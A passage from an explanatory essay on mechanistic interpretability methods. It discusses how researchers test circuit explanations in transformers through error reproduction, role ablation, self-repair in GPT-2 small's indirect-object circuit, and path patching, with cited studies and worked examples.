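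The result also depends on the ablation method. With resample ablation, the 26 heads reproduced 40.6 per cent of the errors, but agreement on correct answers fell to about 91 per cent. One automated circuit for the docstring task showed no such gap, reproducing 69.4 per cent of errors and 65.6 per cent of correct choices. Errors also tend to be close calls, which any small disturbance could change. On a set of science questions, a circuit from the language model Llama 3.1 preserved 80.0 per cent of correct answers and 54.9 per cent of errors. It preserved only 46.7 per cent of the correct answers that were as close as the errors, so closeness could account for the whole gap on those questions. In the IOI task, the gap remained after the same correction.

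Zhang and colleagues then looked for components missing from the IOI circuit. They added 63 attention heads at particular word positions and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong. The larger circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of these errors, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. Random additions with matching structure reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced only 20 per cent, so the added heads do more than make the circuit err more often.

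Some of the added heads supply information about the object in the sentence. In a prompt with "gave a bone to", Zhang and colleagues replaced what these heads read at "bone" with what they would have read at "snack". Such substitutions restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. In 68 of those 107, the correction disappeared when the researchers held the S-Inhibition Heads' output fixed, so the object seems to act largely through heads that were already in the circuit. They don't know which property of the object is responsible.

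When Zhang and colleagues fed the altered signal from the S-Inhibition Heads into the Name Movers of the original circuit, the circuit produced the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The same heads therefore produce both the right answers and these wrong ones, depending on their input. If the errors had come from an unrelated process that overrode the circuit, a mechanist could defend the original circuit by saying that a mechanism need not explain its own failures, just as an account of how a bicycle moves isn't false because it omits the stone that jammed the chain.

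Zhang and colleagues conclude that any circuit meant to explain a model's behaviour must reproduce the model's errors, but that reproducing them is not enough. This is right if the phenomenon is GPT-2 small's choice between the two names. In that case, the heads that read the object are components, and the 26-head circuit is incomplete. The circuit could still describe the mechanism for a narrower phenomenon, the model's choice of the unrepeated name on the prompts where it chooses correctly. But nobody can identify those prompts without first running the full model, so the narrower claim is of little use for predicting what the model will do with a new sentence.

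## Does a component play the role it has been given?

Zhang and colleagues showed that 63 more heads matter to GPT-2 small's mistakes, and they did not need to know what each head does. The same is true of most ablation results. If removing a head lowers the logit difference, the head matters, but the result fits many accounts of what the head does. Calling a head a "Name Mover" is a stronger claim, because it attributes an activity to the head and gives that activity a role in the mechanism. Researchers could agree about which heads matter and disagree about every label, so labels need to be tested separately.

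### Role ablation

One kind of test assumes that ablating components with different roles should cause different deficits. The researcher assigns roles to components using one set of prompts. For each role, she writes down the deficit she expects: which way the output should move, roughly how far, and which inputs should be unaffected. She then ablates the components on new prompts. For comparison, she also ablates other components of similar type, layer and overall importance. "Role ablation" is a working name for this design, not an established term.

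The label "S-Inhibition Heads" has several testable implications. If these heads steer attention away from the repeated name, removing them from the model should raise the logit for "John" in the Mary-and-John sentence as well as lower the one for "Mary". Removing heads that copy "Mary" should lower the logit for "Mary" and leave the one for "John" roughly unchanged. The logit difference would fall in both cases, so the two logits have to be measured separately. Removing the S-Inhibition Heads should also barely affect performance on a sentence with three different names, because it has no repeated name to steer attention away from.

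The new prompts are needed because a model can have hundreds of heads, and on any sample some of them will seem to push towards the wrong answer by chance. Measuring those heads again on the same sample would automatically confirm the label. The comparison components are needed because any ablation of that size might do the same damage, whatever the component's role.

Damaging a component gives better evidence of its role if it causes a specific wrong answer rather than a general decline. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, trained small transformers to look up a value in a list of keys and values. A marker in each query indicates whether the token shown is the key itself or a stand-in that the network must first decode. Khemais edited the weights behind one first-layer MLP to remove the directions that differ between the two kinds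 of query. The network still answered 57 per cent of the stand-in queries correctly. In nearly all the other cases, it gave the value it would have found by treating the stand-in as the key. Together, these two kinds of answer made up 99.3 per cent. So the edit had damaged the decoding and spared the lookup, as we would expect if the MLP's role is to decode the stand-in.

Predictions about one component may not hold for a group. In another of Khemais's networks, deleting a single head made the network decode plain keys, which need no decoding, on 93 per cent of the queries tested, though it still handled stand-ins well. Deleting that head together with the MLP in its layer reversed the error, so that the network used stand-ins without decoding them 97.7 per cent of the time and handled plain keys almost perfectly. Anyone who labelled the head from the first result alone would have predicted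 the wrong deficit for the second deletion. Researchers who assign roles to several components should therefore also write down what they expect when they remove them together.

### Writers and cancellers

The clearest example of the design concerns function vectors. Researchers build one by combining the average outputs of certain attention heads on a task, such as giving antonyms. When they insert the vector into a prompt that contains no examples of the task, the model may perform it anyway. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, asked whether the heads that respond to a task all help with it. (This is Han-yu Wang, who did not work on the IOI circuit.)

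The models were three versions of Pythia, an open language model, with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gives four examples and a query, such as "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The hidden rule in this prompt labels a pair A when its digits add up to more than 7, so the answer is A. The rules belong to two families. Hierarchical rules compare the digits with a threshold or with each other, while modular rules test whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Each model was paired with each family, which makes six settings.

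Wang first used 192 prompts per setting to find heads whose direct effect on the answer depended on the labels in the examples, then added the heads with the largest direct effects of any kind. This gave 20 to 30 candidates. Wang then used 200 pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules to measure how much of the change between the two prompts travelled directly from each head to the output. Heads that moved the answer at least 5 per cent of the way towards the right label counted as "writers", and heads that moved it at least 5 per cent the other way counted as "cancellers". The six settings had 54 writers and 27 cancellers in total, counting a head twice if it qualified on both families of rules.

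Wang then kept these assignments fixed and ablated each group on 500 other prompts per setting. The shifts in the table are changes, under zero ablation, in the log-odds of the right label against the wrong one. A shift of +0.29 multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and a shift of −0.99 cuts them to a little over a third of their original value.

| Setting | Shift without writers | Shift without cancellers | Accuracy, intact (%) | Without cancellers, zero ablation (%) | Without writers, zero ablation (%) | Without writers, mean ablation (%) |
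|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 54.6 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 41.6 | 43.0 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | 60.8 | 65.4 | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 54.8 | 59.6 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 31.2 | 63.4 |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | 56.2 | 59.8 | 55.6 | 63.0 |

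All twelve shifts have the predicted sign, and they keep it under mean ablation. In the first row, removing both groups (all 14 heads) at once produced a shift of almost exactly zero, so an experimenter who ran only that ablation would have concluded that the heads didn't matter.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, as expected if they do harm, but replacing the writers with their average output, which should have lowered it, also raised accuracy in all three modular settings. The intact models were also poor at these tasks. If the digits and rules come up equally often, always giving the label for "not divisible" would score about 71 per cent on the modular task, far better than any of the intact models. An ablation that pushed a model towards the more common label could therefore raise its accuracy without affecting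 how it uses the rule. Ablating random heads matched for layer and size of effect would have helped to rule this out, but Wang did not run this control.

Wang compared the roles with a ranking of heads by importance. On the hierarchical rules, the 20 heads with the largest effects in each model, in either direction, included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the modular rules, the top 20 included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. A list of the most important heads would have mixed the two roles or missed one of them.

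These labels specify only the direction of an activity. They don't predict the size of a deficit or which prompts should be unaffected, and "cancels" doesn't explain how the head produces its effect. Wang began to explain this by shuffling the values a canceller reads while keeping its attention fixed. For the strongest canceller in each setting, this removed between 52 and 83 per cent of its push towards the wrong label. The push therefore depends on what the head reads at each position and can't be just a constant bias.

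### Accounting for one head's whole activity

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the two Negative Name Movers in the IOI circuit, which lower the logit of the right name for no obvious reason. In an earlier paper, *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason by studying this head on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages built to resemble the model's training data. They proposed that the head prevents careless repetition. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", because that word has just appeared. Head 10.7 detects the prediction, attends back to "love", and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". On this account, the head lowers "Mary" in the IOI task because the Name Movers have just predicted a word that occurs earlier in the sentence.

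McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to test two parts of the proposal. The first is that the head should suppress any word it attends to. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, the word was among the ten tokens that the head's output matrices suppress most. The second is that if earlier layers predict a word, the head should attend to copies of that word earlier in the text. To test this, they computed the head's query from the vector for each predicted word and compared it with the keys of every word in the vocabulary. The best match was the word itself in 95.7 per cent of cases. A head that matched identical words would also do well on this test, so they repeated it with the vectors that represent words as inputs instead of predictions, and the match was much poorer.

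They then ablated everything about the head except its stated role. From each word the head attended to, they kept only the part of its output that lowers that same word's logit. They also kept only the 5 per cent of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and used average values for the rest. To score the result, they measured how far the model's predictions moved from those of the intact model:

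$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{role kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}.$$

$D$ is the average KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A score of 1 would mean that the role accounts for the head's entire direct effect on the output, and a score of 0 would mean that keeping the role was no better than removing the head. The score was 0.769.

This test is demanding because it covers the whole range of text and counts anything else the head does against the label. The evidence for the label is stronger on what the head writes than on what makes it attend. Restricting outputs alone recovered 81.1 per cent of the effect and restricting attention alone recovered 95.2 per cent, but the attention restriction is looser because the head can still divide its attention freely among the selected words. When McDougall and colleagues used a stricter version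 that kept only the part of the query representing predicted words, it recovered less of the effect. They also could not explain when the head acts strongly and when it hardly acts at all.

### Checking an operation directly

Copy suppression shows why it helps to test an operation separately from its effects on behaviour. Wang and colleagues ran their copying test on the Negative Name Movers with the sign of the heads' matrices reversed. The name was among the top five tokens 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head. These heads therefore do the opposite of copying, which is a finding about their activity. McDougall and colleagues later studied ordinary text and found a role for that activity outside a single task.

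A different check suits components meant to combine two conditions. In the toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", the neuron is supposed to work as an AND gate. An experimenter could test this by recording its activation on "Nobel Peace", "Nobel chair", "world Peace" and "world chair". Activations of 5, 0, 0 and 0 fit an AND gate. Activations of 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0 would mean that the neuron adds the evidence from the two words. Ablating the neuron on "Nobel Peace" removes an activation of 5 in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two operations.

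A component can pass its check and still contribute little to the behaviour. *A05 — MDC / Glennan New Mechanism* lists the case of a component that performs its operation correctly but whose weights connect it only weakly to the next stage. Such a component performs the activity that its label names, but may not play the role.

### When two heads do the same job

Redundancy can make a correct label look false. Suppose two heads each write 1 when a prompt contains a cue and 0 when it doesn't, and the model answers "yes" if the sum is at least 1. With the cue, the sum is 2. Removing either head leaves 1, so the answer stays "yes", and a researcher who ablates one head at a time will conclude that neither matters. Without the cue, the sum is 0 and the answer is "no". Copying in either head's output from a prompt with the cue raises the sum to 1 and changes the answer to "yes", so a researcher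 who patches one head at a time will conclude that each head carries the cue on its own.

The second researcher is closer to the truth, since both heads signal the cue. This is the OR circuit that Heimersheim and Nanda used to show that noising and denoising can give conflicting results. Because every sum is a whole number, we can put the cut-off at 0.5 without changing any answer. The sum is then 1.5 above the cut-off for the prompt with the cue and 0.5 below it for the other prompt. Each intervention moves the sum by 1, which is enough to cross the cut-off from below but not from above.

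Khemais proved that the two methods can disagree for another reason, even when an experimenter applies both to the same prompt. The proof assumes that each component $i$ adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by a number $\alpha_i(x)$ that depends on the input $x$, and that the model decides by the sign of a linear score. Let $\beta_i$ be the effect of one unit of component $i$ on that score. Take a donor prompt $x_A$ and a receiver prompt $x_B$. Copying the component's value from donor to receiver changes the receiver's score by

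$$\beta_i\,\bigl(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\bigr),$$

while deleting the component changes it by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

The effect of patching a component depends on how much its output differs between the two prompts, while the effect of ablating it depends on its output on one of them. Either effect can be large when the other is small. A head that writes 5 on both prompts has a large effect when deleted and none when patched. In the example above, each head writes 0 on the prompt without the cue, so deleting it there changes nothing, but patching it changes the sum by 1.

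Khemais also gives a case in which every patch flips the decision and no single ablation does. Two components each contribute 1 on the donor and −0.5 on the receiver, and the rest of the model contributes nothing. The donor's score is therefore 2 and the receiver's is −1. Patching either component raises the receiver's score by 1.5, to 0.5, which changes its sign. Deleting either raises the score by only 0.5, to −0.5, so it stays negative. The construction works for any larger number of components if the rest of the model contributes a suitable constant.

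When an ablation does less damage than patching led researchers to expect, they often suppose that other components reacted to the loss. Khemais's construction shows that the mismatch can appear without any such reaction. In the network that decoded stand-ins, patching the first-layer MLP changed the answer on 85 per cent of pairs, yet editing its weights left 57 per cent of answers correct. Khemais treats this as an instance of the theorem. The two measures do disagree about the MLP, but the search had found only one component that could flip the answer by itself, so the result is poor evidence that duplicates were the reason. The theorem's assumptions are also too strict for real networks, because deleting a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. Across 39 ablations of Khemais's trained networks, the additive model predicted the network's answer less often when this interaction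 was larger.

If two components may be redundant, the predicted deficit has to cover their joint removal: nothing when either goes, and failure when both do. Wang and colleagues built this idea into a criterion they call completeness. They imagined a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A description that includes only one of them reproduces the behaviour perfectly and still omits half the mechanism. The omission shows up when the experimenter removes the same components from the circuit and from the full model, because the circuit fails and the model doesn't. In symbols, the gap

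$$\bigl|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\bigr|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of the circuit's components, where $F$ is the average logit difference, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the model.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A search that added one component at a time to maximise the gap found sets where it reached 3.09, 87 per cent of the normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained them. So even the version of the IOI circuit that includes the backups leaves out something that takes over when certain combinations of heads are missing.

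### Self-repair in the IOI circuit

Later components sometimes act differently after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. The Backup Name Movers in GPT-2 small are the classic case. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

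A rise in the backups' contribution doesn't prove that they make the repair, so Gong and colleagues prevented the rise. They removed the Name Movers again but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads at their intact outputs instead lowered it by a further 0.27 on average, but with a spread of 0.37, so the comparison isn't decisive.

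To find backups without knowing them in advance, they ablated each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the Name Movers removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues proved that no score for single heads in the intact model can always identify backups, because a perfectly dormant backup and a useless head would look identical in that model.

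Some of the 94 per cent comes from how the target list was made. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups for their influence after the Name Movers were removed, which is close to what the new method measures. But Gong and colleagues used good controls. They searched 5,000 random trios of heads for the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, in damage to the task and in effect on the model's output. Removing these trios instead brought the figure down to 40 per cent, no better than guessing, so the backups respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular.

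The Negative Name Movers also contribute to the repair, alongside the backups. Once the Name Movers stop predicting "Mary", these heads suppress it less, and its logit recovers. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in all the heads after the Name Movers and attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair to the two negative heads. They also found that the Name Movers' output makes the negative heads attend more to the name and the backups attend less, so removing that output has the reverse effect on both.

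Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explanation applies generally and that nothing switches on when a component disappears. Their main task was to judge statements true or false, in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal from these core neurons by degrees and measured what each later component contributed to the right verdict. Within the normal range, the contribution followed a straight line:

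$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The strength of the core signal is $\lambda$, which is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when the signal has the value for the opposite verdict. The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how component $r$ responds to changes in $\lambda$. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component supports the right verdict more as the core supports it less, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. One neuron in Google's Gemma model opposed the right verdict by 2.1 when the core was working normally and supported it by 3.9 when they pushed the core signal far enough toward the opposite verdict.

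Of the 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. A component that switched on in an emergency would have stayed flat and then jumped. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted those at two intermediate strengths to within about 9 per cent of the component's range. Ahmad and colleagues admit that other smooth curves would also have passed this test. They chose components whose outputs were related to truth or falsity, so the proportion of counterweights is weak evidence about networks in general. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

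Their view fits the figures from Gong and colleagues fairly well, though it seems to conflict with the description of backups as dormant. The eight backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and contributed 1.68 without the Name Movers, so their slope is negative whatever their resting level. Perfect dormancy is a limiting case that matters for Gong and colleagues' proof, and the IOI backups only come near it.

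The straight-line law also affects how to predict the size of a deficit. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to 2 removes the signal. Setting it to 0, as zero ablation does, reverses and doubles the signal on true statements ($\lambda = -2$) and doubles it on false ones ($\lambda = 2$), though the experimenter may think she has deleted it. To predict the size of a role ablation's effect, she therefore needs to specify how far the intervention moves the signal on each prompt.

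### Does self-repair violate modularity?

Self-repair seems compatible with Woodward's modularity requirement. Removing three heads changes what eight others do, but the weights of these backups are unchanged, so they are only responding to different inputs by the same rules. Ahmad and colleagues' results support this reading, because one fixed slope describes a component's behaviour with and without the ablation. The step that rescales the stream between layers seems to explain little of self-repair. Earlier researchers had credited it with part of the effect, but Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they examined to it.

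This defence of modularity would work for any division of the network into components, including the division into four blocks of three layers, because ablating one component's output never alters another component's weights. A division can fail the requirement only when the rules are the ones in the circuit's description, such as "copies the name" or "does nothing on this task".

At that level, self-repair can make a description false. Someone who observed only the intact model might report that a backup head contributes almost nothing to identifying indirect objects. That accurately summarizes what the head normally does, but as a general rule, it fails once the Name Movers are removed. A circuit that omits the backups similarly implies that GPT-2 small will lose most of its preference for "Mary" without the Name Movers, but the model keeps about nine-tenths of that preference.

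Heads may still be the right parts despite this failure, because the rule may just be incomplete. A fuller rule would be that the head attends to a name and copies it, but less strongly the more the Name Movers have already written that name. This rule covers both the intact model and the damaged one, and it fits what McDougall and colleagues found about the backups' attention. Unlike the simpler label, it also predicts that strengthening the Name Movers' output should make the backups copy less than they normally do. However, McDougall and colleagues could not complete the rule. When they removed from the Name Movers' output the direction that directly raises the right name's logit, most of the backups behaved much as before. The signal these heads respond to must lie largely in other directions, and nobody has identified it.

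## Are the connections between the components real?

A list of important heads can account for nearly all of a behaviour without showing how the heads work together. Given "The organization estimates that 40-", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) kept the MLPs running and found that heads 8.8 and 9.1 alone recovered 72.8 per cent of the model's behaviour on such prompts. Eight of the 144 heads recovered 98.0 per cent. We can't tell from either figure whether 8.8 feeds 9.1 or whether both read the number and write to the output independently, which would be a different mechanism with the same parts.

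Productive continuity requires a named activity for every arrow. Path patching is the closest test of this that circuit researchers have, because it changes what one component passes to another while leaving the other connections alone. Treating it as a test of productive continuity is an interpretation, since its developers present it only as a way of locating a behaviour in a network.

### How path patching works

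Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the IOI circuit. It measures the influence of one head, the sender, on a receiver that might use its output. The receiver is either the final state of the residual stream or the query, key or value of a later head. Suppose the sender is head 7.9 and the receiver is the query of head 9.9, a Name Mover.

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", then on the same sentence with three unrelated names. Store all the activations from both runs.
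2. Run the Mary-and-John sentence again. Freeze every head at its stored output for that sentence, except 7.9, which gets its output from the three-name sentence. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisation.
3. Record the query that 9.9 would form from the resulting stream. The head itself is frozen, so the new query does not affect anything yet.
4. Run the Mary-and-John sentence one last time with nothing frozen. Overwrite 9.9's query with the recorded one, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the logit difference.

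Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The freezing distinguishes path patching from ordinary activation patching. If 7.9 influenced 9.9 through 8.6, an ordinary patch would include that indirect influence, but step 2 blocks it.

Step 2 doesn't block routes through the MLPs, so a "direct" connection in the IOI diagram can pass through one or more MLP layers. The diagram gives those layers no activity. By the standard of productive continuity, such an arrow may leave out a step.

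Patching the receiving head's query or key tests whether the sending head affects where the receiver attends, and patching its value tests whether the sender affects what the receiver moves. Two heads can be connected through the query, key or value alone.

Testing every pair by hand is slow, so researchers have automated the search. Barez and colleagues write the effect of the connection from component $i$ to component $j$ as

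$$s_{ij}(x) = M(f_\theta(x)) - M\bigl(f_\theta(x_{[e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde{h}]})\bigr),$$

where $M$ is the performance measure, $f_\theta(x)$ is the normal run, and the second term is the run in which that one connection $e_{ij}$ carries a replacement value $\tilde{h}$. A method called ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It removes any connection whose effect is smaller than a chosen threshold, and then examines what feeds the ones it kept.

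### When path effects add up

Take a network with two internal values, $a$ and $b$, where $b$ copies $a$ and the output is

$$y = 2a + 3b.$$

In the clean run $a = 1$, so $b = 1$ and $y = 5$. In the corrupted run $a = 0$, so $b = 0$ and $y = 0$. The total effect of $a$ is 5. To patch the direct path, we set $a$ to 0 in the term $2a$ but hold $b$ at 1. The output falls to 3, so this path contributes 2. To patch the path through $b$, we keep $a$ at 1 in the term $2a$ and set $b$ to 0. The output falls to 2, so this path contributes 3. The two effects sum to 5. An experimenter who only ablated $a$ would have found the total effect but not how it divides between the two paths.

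The separate effects of the two paths sum to the total effect because the network only adds. Suppose the last step caps the output at 2, so that $y = \min(2,\ 2a + 3b)$. The clean output is then 2 and the corrupted output is 0. Patching the direct path leaves 3 before the cap, and patching the other path leaves 2, so the output stays at 2 both times. Each path therefore appears to have no effect, although together they account for the whole change from 2 to 0. If the last step instead subtracts 2 and replaces negative results with zero, the total effect is 3, but the separate effects are 2 and 3, which sum to more than the total. MLPs, the softmax and layer normalisation are all nonlinear, so either kind of mismatch can occur in a transformer.

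An automated search can miss connections in the capped network. If it removed each connection separately and compared the result with the intact model, it would discard both. ACDC keeps its earlier removals in place, so it would discard whichever connection it tested first and keep the other. Its circuit would then reproduce the behaviour but contain only one of the two connections.

The size of an arrow therefore depends on what else the experimenter has patched. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) measures the effects of paths through one neuron in 3,001 contexts, which differ in how many of the 127 other neurons in its layer are also patched. Ordinary path patching covers only the context in which no other neuron is patched. The paper's alternative adds up how strongly the output responds to a path as the input moves gradually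 from the baseline to the real one. In the network that subtracts 2, the output starts to respond when $a$ reaches 0.4. Over the remaining 0.6, the direct path contributes $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ and the path through $b$ contributes $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, and these do sum to 3. But the calculation relies on inputs between the two endpoints. An image can be partly darkened and still be an image, but ordinary text has nothing halfway between "John" and "Peter".

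### Tracing the IOI circuit back from the logits

Wang and colleagues first looked for the heads that directly affect the output. They then looked for the heads that directly affect those heads. The table lists the connections they found.

| Receiver | Heads with a notable direct effect |
|---|---|
| Final stream at "to" | Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowers the logit difference; patching 10.7 or 11.10 raises it |
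| Name Movers' queries at "to" | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| S-Inhibition Heads' values at the second "John" | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-Inhibition Heads' keys at the second "John" | 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 help; 0.1 and 3.0 hinder |
| S-Inhibition Heads' queries at "to" | None |
| Induction Heads' keys at "went" | 2.2, 4.11 |

Two of the Duplicate Token Heads, 0.1 and 3.0, help the model choose Mary through their effect on the S-Inhibition Heads' values, but their effect on the same heads' keys works against that choice. Ablating the two heads would have shown only the net effect.

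The table also has gaps where no experiment was run. Wang and colleagues did not patch the Name Movers' values, because those heads already appeared to copy whatever they attend to. They skipped the keys because Mary's name comes early in the sentence, before much task-specific information is available. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the table lacks arrows there because Wang and colleagues chose not to test those connections.

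They published the effects of single heads as charts, but gave numbers for some follow-up experiments, which help to show what the arrows carry. When they patched all four S-Inhibition Heads' connections to the Name Movers' queries at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They also replaced the output of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with values from sentences with a different position signal. The resulting fall in logit difference was at least 88 per cent of the fall from altering the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing John's name but not his position produced less than 8 per cent of that fall. The earlier heads therefore supply the position of the first "John" and very little about his name. The S-Inhibition Heads must get the name another way, perhaps directly from the word they attend to.

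This last experiment patched whole outputs rather than single connections, but it complements the path patching results. Path patching had shown that the connection from the earlier heads to the S-Inhibition Heads matters, and changing one property of the sentence at a time showed what information that connection carries.

One weakness of the method as a test of a chain is that everything downstream responds when the receiver changes, including heads outside the circuit. So testing the connection from a Duplicate Token Head to an S-Inhibition Head can confirm that it affects the answer, but not that the effect continues through the Name Movers. McDermott's dog bite is a reason not to assume that it does. To confirm the whole chain, a researcher has to patch the whole path.

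Considering connections may also help researchers find a smaller set of parts. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, compared automated path patching with pruning, which scores heads by their weights and activations and deletes those with the lowest scores. On GPT-2 small, the path-patching circuits were at least 48 per cent smaller than equally well-performing circuits from ordinary pruning. Much of the difference came from how pruning scored the heads, although Andersen and colleagues link it to pruning's disregard for how heads interact. When they instead scored heads by how much their activations differed between a prompt and its corrupted version, the pruned circuit for choosing "he" or "she" shrank from 87 heads to 38. This version of pruning also ignores connections, yet on at least one task its circuit was only about 4 per cent larger than the one from path patching.

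### Testing a whole diagram

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching from single connections to complete hypotheses. Each hypothesis is that only a certain set of paths from input to output matters. To test it, they give the original input to those paths and a different input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should not change.

Separate paths often share components, so they first unfold the network until each path has its own copy of the input. A two-layer network in which every layer adds to a stream has four paths, and its output becomes

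$$y = f_1\bigl(f_0(x_3) + x_2\bigr) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

Here $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the layers, and $x_0$ to $x_3$ are copies of one input. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, an experimenter changes $x_3$ and leaves the other copies unchanged.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the network in which only the named paths carry the real input an approximate abstraction of the original. The idea comes from work on causal abstraction, where a simpler causal model stands in for a complicated one and should respond to interventions in the same way. They score the match with the kind of ratio that McDougall and colleagues used for head 10.7, comparing the error when they keep only the named paths with the error when they keep none. The error is the average difference from the intact network's output, or from its loss on the correct next word.

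Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, a circuit that researchers had considered well understood. In the standard account, an induction head forms its query from the current word, its key from a previous-token head, and its value from the word it attends to. They tested the account on 100,000 passages of ordinary web text. With only the value restricted to its standard source, the account explained 64.1 per cent of the two induction heads' effect on the model's loss. The figure was 48.7 per cent with only the query restricted, 53.3 per cent with only the key restricted, and 28.2 per cent with all three restricted.

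They improved the account by adding routes. Some first-layer heads attend to their own position and pass on a transformed copy of the word there, and including them raised the figure to 48.6 per cent. Letting the heads match a phrase of several words instead of a single word raised it to 55.2 per cent. They then looked at the words on which the reduced model still did badly, many of which were names that had already appeared in the passage. One of the two heads seemed to have a second function, which they call parroting. It makes some words more likely to recur because they have already occurred, regardless of which words precede them. Adding the routes for this brought the total to 73.5 per cent.

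So the description of the induction circuit in small models is nearly complete only for induction. On ordinary text, the same heads have other inputs and perform another activity. The original description left out this activity, and testing the connections revealed it.

A high score would not have shown that the omitted paths are inactive. If a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical heads, any majority is enough for a perfect score, and other kinds of redundancy have the same effect. Paths can also cancel each other out. If one adds $x$ to the output and another adds $-x$, patching either one alone changes the output, but patching both with the same replacement input does not. A hypothesis that omits both paths can therefore score perfectly. It is acceptable as a compact prediction of the output, but it is incomplete as a description of what happens inside the network because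 it omits two real activities.

### When patching changes a component's role

Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, used both ablation and patching on a small transformer that decides whether a jet, a spray of particles produced in a collision at CERN, came from a top quark. Setting one first-layer head to zero lowered the log-odds of "top" by 1.49, and doing the same to a second-layer head lowered them by 1.47. From these results, the two heads look equally important, with no sign that they do different jobs.

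Rai and Ganguly then copied each head's clean output into a corrupted run. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of the clean result, the first-layer head scored +4.25 and the second-layer head −2.48. They therefore called the first a primary source, which carries the signal by itself, and the second a relay, which is useful only when the source's signal reaches it. They also measured the connections, and found that patching the source changed the relay's output by 1.40, while patching a weaker source in the same layer changed it by 0.85.

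The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers don't support it well. The clean and corrupted runs differed by only 0.068 in average log-odds, and the corrupted jets looked slightly more like top quarks than the clean ones. Dividing by such a small gap inflates the scores. In absolute terms, the patches moved the log-odds by only about 0.29 and 0.17, in opposite directions. Rai and Ganguly don't describe freezing the other heads, so their "direct effects" may include indirect ones. They measure a connection by how much the receiver's output changes, which shows influence on the receiver but not on the decision.

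They also built up the circuit one head at a time, scoring it by the chance that the model ranks a random top jet above a random other jet. Adding the supposed relay as the fifth head raised the score from 0.909 to 0.947, a larger gain than from any earlier addition. This fits the description of a relay. But to establish that the head needs the others, they would also have to show that it does little on its own when added first.

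*Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar contrast in language models that follow instructions. Ablating some later heads affected the behaviour, but transplanting their weights into a base model that lacked the instruction signal restored little of it. Transplanting the weights of neurons earlier in the network restored substantially more. The paper interprets the heads as routing the signal and the neurons as possible sources of it. Because the method transplants weights instead of patching paths, it identifies candidate sources and routers but does not test the connections between them.

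### Routes in the weights

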